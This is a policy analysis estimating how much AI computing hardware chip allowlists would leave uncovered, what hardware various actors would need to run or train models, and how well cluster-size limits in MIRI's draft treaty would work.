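No AI chip is known to enforce an allowlist today, so all the hardware counted so far is uncovered. On paper it came to about 62 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in mid-2026, half in data-centre accelerators and half in gaming cards, PCs and phones. Firmware updates might extend an allowlist to most of the accelerators. The remaining hardware would still be more than enough for a criminal group, a large company or a state. Their main difficulty would be gathering enough chips in one place unnoticed.

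### Adding up the counts

For a laptop NPU that performs 45 trillion operations a second, the conversion to H100e is

45 trillion ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 0.023 H100e

so 100 million such laptops make about 2.3 million H100e. The NPUs in AI PCs range from about 11 trillion operations a second to 45 trillion or more, which puts the 160 million AI PCs somewhere around 0.9 million to 3.6 million H100e. The table uses 2 million and ignores the small contribution of older PCs. For phones it assumes 40 trillion operations a second, which may be generous.

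The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The table therefore counts a gaming card with at least 24 GB of memory as 0.3 H100e and one with less memory as 0.1, which is probably too high for the oldest cards.

H100e does not measure memory bandwidth, so the table lists bandwidth in a separate column. Epoch AI puts the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes (TB) per second, and calls this a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models. The figure seems to describe the stock at about the end of 2025, which was 20 million H100e, so the average was about 3.5 TB/s per H100e. The table applies that ratio to every accelerator. For consumer devices, it assumes 1 TB/s for large gaming cards, 0.3 for smaller ones, 0.083 for PCs and 0.05 for phones.

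| Class, mid-2026 | Devices | H100e | Bandwidth (million TB/s) | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | 11 million | 21 million | 74 | weight coverage, refusal |
| Google TPU and Amazon Trainium | 9 million | 7.5 million | 26 | weight coverage, refusal; root of trust if owners may not hold the keys |
| AMD Instinct | 1 million | 1.5 million | 5 | weight coverage, refusal; root of trust unclear |
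| Chinese accelerators | 3 million | 1.3 million | 5 | weight coverage, refusal; root of trust unclear |
| Nvidia A100 | 1 million | 0.4 million | 1 | probably all three |
| Gaming cards, at least 24 GB | 4.5 million | 1.4 million | 5 | weight coverage, refusal; root of trust in part |
| Other gaming cards, at least 8 GB | 100 million | 10 million | 30 | same as larger cards |
| PCs with at least 16 GB | 450 million | 2 million | 37 | weight coverage, refusal; root of trust in part |
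| GenAI-capable phones | 860 million | 17 million | 43 | weight coverage, refusal |

The device counts come from the earlier estimates, except those for Google, Amazon and AMD. The counts for those three companies are based on quarterly shipments in Epoch AI's sales database, with a rough allowance for 2026.

Accelerators make up less than 2% of these devices but about half of the computing power and bandwidth. The estimate for consumer devices is much less certain. For example, if phones average 20 trillion operations a second instead of 40 trillion, the total falls by 8.5 million H100e.

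The table already includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because Epoch AI counts chips by maker. An H100 that ended up in Shenzhen is in the Nvidia row, so adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100e would count them twice.

Smuggling affects how much of the stock an update could reach. If every legal owner of a Hopper or Blackwell chip installed licensing firmware, and Google and Amazon honestly updated their own chips, the updates would cover about 28 million of the 32 million H100e in accelerators. The remaining 4 million or so are smuggled Nvidia chips, A100s, and AMD and Chinese chips. Even this optimistic case leaves out nearly all gaming cards and PCs.

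### Why scattered devices do less than their total

According to the table, phones have more than twice the computing power of all Google's and Amazon's accelerators combined. But nobody could use phones the way those accelerators are used, because a phone has only a few gigabytes of spare memory, slows down when it gets hot and spends most of the day in someone's pocket. The table's totals are a much better guide to work that splits into small independent jobs, such as thousands of people each running a small model, than to one large job, which would require the devices to exchange data over home internet connections.

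Running a large model across several homes is possible but slow. Twenty homes with a 24 GB gaming card each could hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, but every token would have to pass through all twenty. The cards need about 20 milliseconds in total to read the weights, but if a message takes 30 milliseconds to get from one home to the next, sending each token through the chain adds 0.6 seconds. That allows about 1.6 tokens per second, or nearly two hours for a 10,000-token answer. The group could work on twenty conversations at once, with each conversation at a different card, and reach about 32 tokens per second in total. A 32,000-token prompt would add roughly a minute, because each home has to upload about 320 megabytes. The chain also stops whenever one owner switches off a computer, unless the group keeps spares.

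Training is affected far more. A 24 GB card has enough memory to train a model of at most about 1.5 billion parameters by the standard method. Many homes could each train a copy of such a model and combine their updates every few hundred steps. Each exchange would transfer about 6 GB, which would take 16 minutes at 50 megabits per second. That is tolerable if it happens every hour or two.

A 32-billion-parameter model has to be split among at least 22 cards. For every token of training data, each card then sends about 10 kilobytes forward to the next card and another 10 back. At 50 megabits per second, a chain of 22 homes could process about 310 tokens per second. Now take a training run of 10^24 operations, slightly less than developers used for some well-known open-weight models of 2024 and 2025. For a model of this size, that means about 5.2 trillion tokens:

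10^24 ÷ (6 × 32 billion parameters) ≈ 5.2 trillion tokens

Finishing in 100 days would take about 1,900 chains, or 42,000 gaming cards. Those cards are nominally equivalent to nearly 13,000 H100s, but 117 H100s in one building, running at half their peak speed, could do the same work in the same time. The home network would waste about 99% of its computing power. Compressing the messages could reduce the waste severalfold, and faster connections would also help, but the home network would still be much less efficient.

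### What each kind of user would need

**One person running one model** needs a single device, such as a 24 GB gaming card for Qwen 3.8 27B or a 512 GB desktop for GLM-5.2. A regulator can learn almost nothing about this user from H100e totals, since the user could still easily find a machine if the uncovered stock shrank by 95%.

**A criminal group running hundreds of copies** can store the weights once, but each agent needs its own cache. Suppose the group runs 300 agents on GLM-5.2, each with a 100,000-token record of its work. If the cache takes 62 kilobytes per token, as Qwen 3.8 27B's roughly does, the memory needed for the weights and caches is

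377 GB + (300 × 6.2 GB) ≈ 2,240 GB

or 28 chips with 80 GB each. With the 262 kilobytes per token of a more ordinary design, it would be 103 chips.

An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so each agent could write at most about 42 tokens per second. Since the GB300 reached only about half its predicted speed in Epoch AI's test, 20 tokens per second is a safer guess.

Second-hand A100s with 80 GB would also work, though more slowly. At $5,000 to $10,000 each, they would cost the group between $140,000 and about $1 million and make up no more than 0.01% of the A100s ever sold. The group could also give each agent its own gaming card and a smaller model. Three hundred cards at $3,000 each would cost $900,000 and draw up to 135 kilowatts.

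**A company serving millions** needs much more hardware. If 10 million daily users each receive 10,000 tokens a day and peak demand is three times the average, the company must generate about 3.5 million tokens per second at peak. If every user runs an agent with a 100,000-token record, each H100 generates about 225 tokens per second at half its theoretical speed, so the company needs about 15,000 of them. With ordinary 4,000-token conversations, the same memory holds 25 times as many users, and the company needs about 600 H100s. Both figures leave out the work of reading prompts, so the real numbers would be higher.

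Fifteen thousand H100s are less than 0.5% of the 4 million H100e that updates would probably not reach. But a company with 10 million customers has to advertise, take payments and keep its service online, so a government could find it without relying on controls in its chips. The allowlist would matter mainly if the company operated from a country that tolerated its business.

**A state with a hidden programme** might want to train its own model. The largest training run in a summary by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Repeating it in 100 days would take about 58,000 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so a run one year further along that trend would need about 290,000 H100s over the same period.

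| User | Task | Hardware needed | Share of comparable uncovered hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | one 27-billion-parameter model | 1 gaming card | 1 in 4.5 million |
| Criminal group | 300 agents on GLM-5.2 | 28–103 chips with 80 GB | up to 0.01% of A100s |
| Company | 10 million daily users | 600–15,000 H100s | 0.02–0.4% of 4 million H100e |
| State | a frontier training run in 100 days | 58,000–290,000 H100s | 1.5–7% of 4 million H100e |

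The state's share is the largest, but the Chinese accelerators alone would be enough for the bigger run, at least in theory. A government that controlled its own chipmaker might not need uncovered hardware, since it could have the maker sign an exception.

Hiding the chips would be harder than getting them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By these estimates, a frontier training run would be easy to detect, but the criminal group would be nearly undetectable.

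A state that only wanted to run models could also do so with fairly few chips. Ten thousand agents on GLM-5.2 would take about 900 to 3,400 H100s by the same arithmetic, which is in or near the range where Scher and colleagues are unsure.

### Is partial coverage worth having?

Aarne and Petrie expect the most powerful models to be the largest source of international risk. Those models need the most powerful chips, which are concentrated among a few owners. An allowlist covering those chips would make it much harder to train frontier models or serve millions of people in secret, even if it didn't reach other hardware.

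This view mostly leaves out models that already exist. According to Aarne and Petrie's own list of possible attacks, someone has to compromise a large number of chips to get around rules on developing AI, but only a few to break rules on how people deploy or fine-tune a model. People who want to run or fine-tune an open-weight model don't need to compromise any chips, because they can buy uncovered ones.

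Scher and colleagues object to schemes that cover only new chips because they think the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This argument is persuasive for training if someone can gather the old chips together, but misuse may require only one machine.

How much the uncovered hardware matters depends on what the models it runs can do. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The leading open model was GLM-5.3. A criminal group with a few dozen chips can therefore probably run a model about as good at hacking as the best models were in spring 2026.

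Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is mildly reassuring, but the polls were only three months apart, and a survey of individuals would probably miss a rise in attacks on companies. The polls also don't measure the risk from biological weapons, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

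An allowlist could still be worthwhile if it stopped most casual misuse and made large-scale misuse expensive. But its supporters would have to defend it on those grounds, not as a way to deny everyone access to dangerous open-weight models.

### Limits on the size of a cluster

The practical compromise is to regulate only clusters above a certain size. Scher and colleagues at MIRI set the line at 16 H100-equivalents. They define the unit by 16-bit speed and Epoch AI defines it by 8-bit speed, but the two usually give similar counts because most chips run about twice as fast at half the precision. Their proposal also covers any set of chips with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

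Under the draft, every covered cluster must be in a facility that inspectors can monitor, so owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. The signatories would have 120 days to find and register everything. As an alternative, Scher and colleagues suggest doing this in stages, starting with data centres of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then those of more than 10,000 in the next thirty.

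They chose 16 largely because of how long illegal training would take. The draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and bans those above 10^24. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban starts at 10^23. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need:

| Limit | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | 10^22 | 7.3 days |
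| Ban on further training of older models | 10^23 | 73 days |
| Ban on all training | 10^24 | 2 years |

The draft does not exempt any type of consumer hardware. Its definition of an AI chip includes GPUs, NPUs and even hardware that its maker did not intend for AI. Households stay under the limit, which is equivalent to 16 H100s, because they own so little of this hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a hobbyist's few old games consoles would not reach the limit. Measured by memory, the limit allows 53 gaming cards with 24 GB each. It might allow only two desktops with 512 GB of shared memory, although three of them would have a tiny fraction of the computing power of 16 H100s.

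Chips in different homes could count as one cluster if someone networks them to work together, but such a network could be hard to find. The draft asks governments to make a reasonable effort to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and most purchases of a single gaming card would fall below that threshold.

Other proposals put the line elsewhere or leave it open:

- **US export rule of November 2026.** Its threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 47 times MIRI's.
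- **An earlier treaty draft.** The website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a version that would centralise all clusters "above a small size" and the vast majority of AI chips.
- **Aguirre's proposal.** In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency that would agree limits on computation with its member states. AI hardware would report its use directly to the agency, and standards would apply to running models as well as training them. Most home computers would presumably fall below any threshold the agency chose.

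MIRI's limit suits its purpose of preventing new and more dangerous models, but it would do little to stop people from misusing existing ones. Sixteen H100s can hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits and, with the smaller cache, about 145 agents with 100,000 tokens each. Three unconnected clusters just under the limit could run the criminal group's 300 agents.

Fine-tuning would also remain easy. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the amount that requires approval. A single large gaming card could do this in a few hours.

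Scher and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that governments can't feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public, though governments can prevent large modifications. They add that if a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also need more invasive controls on inference. A memory limit would have to be below about 377 GB to prevent even one copy of GLM-5.2 from running, and one desktop computer can have more than that.

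Any fixed limit also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two and 0.6 after three. It would reach the level of an ordinary consumer PC after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Running models also gets cheaper. Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though better chips and lower prices account for part of that.

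This is why the draft also restricts research into more efficient AI methods. Scher and colleagues expect widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if that research continued. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.
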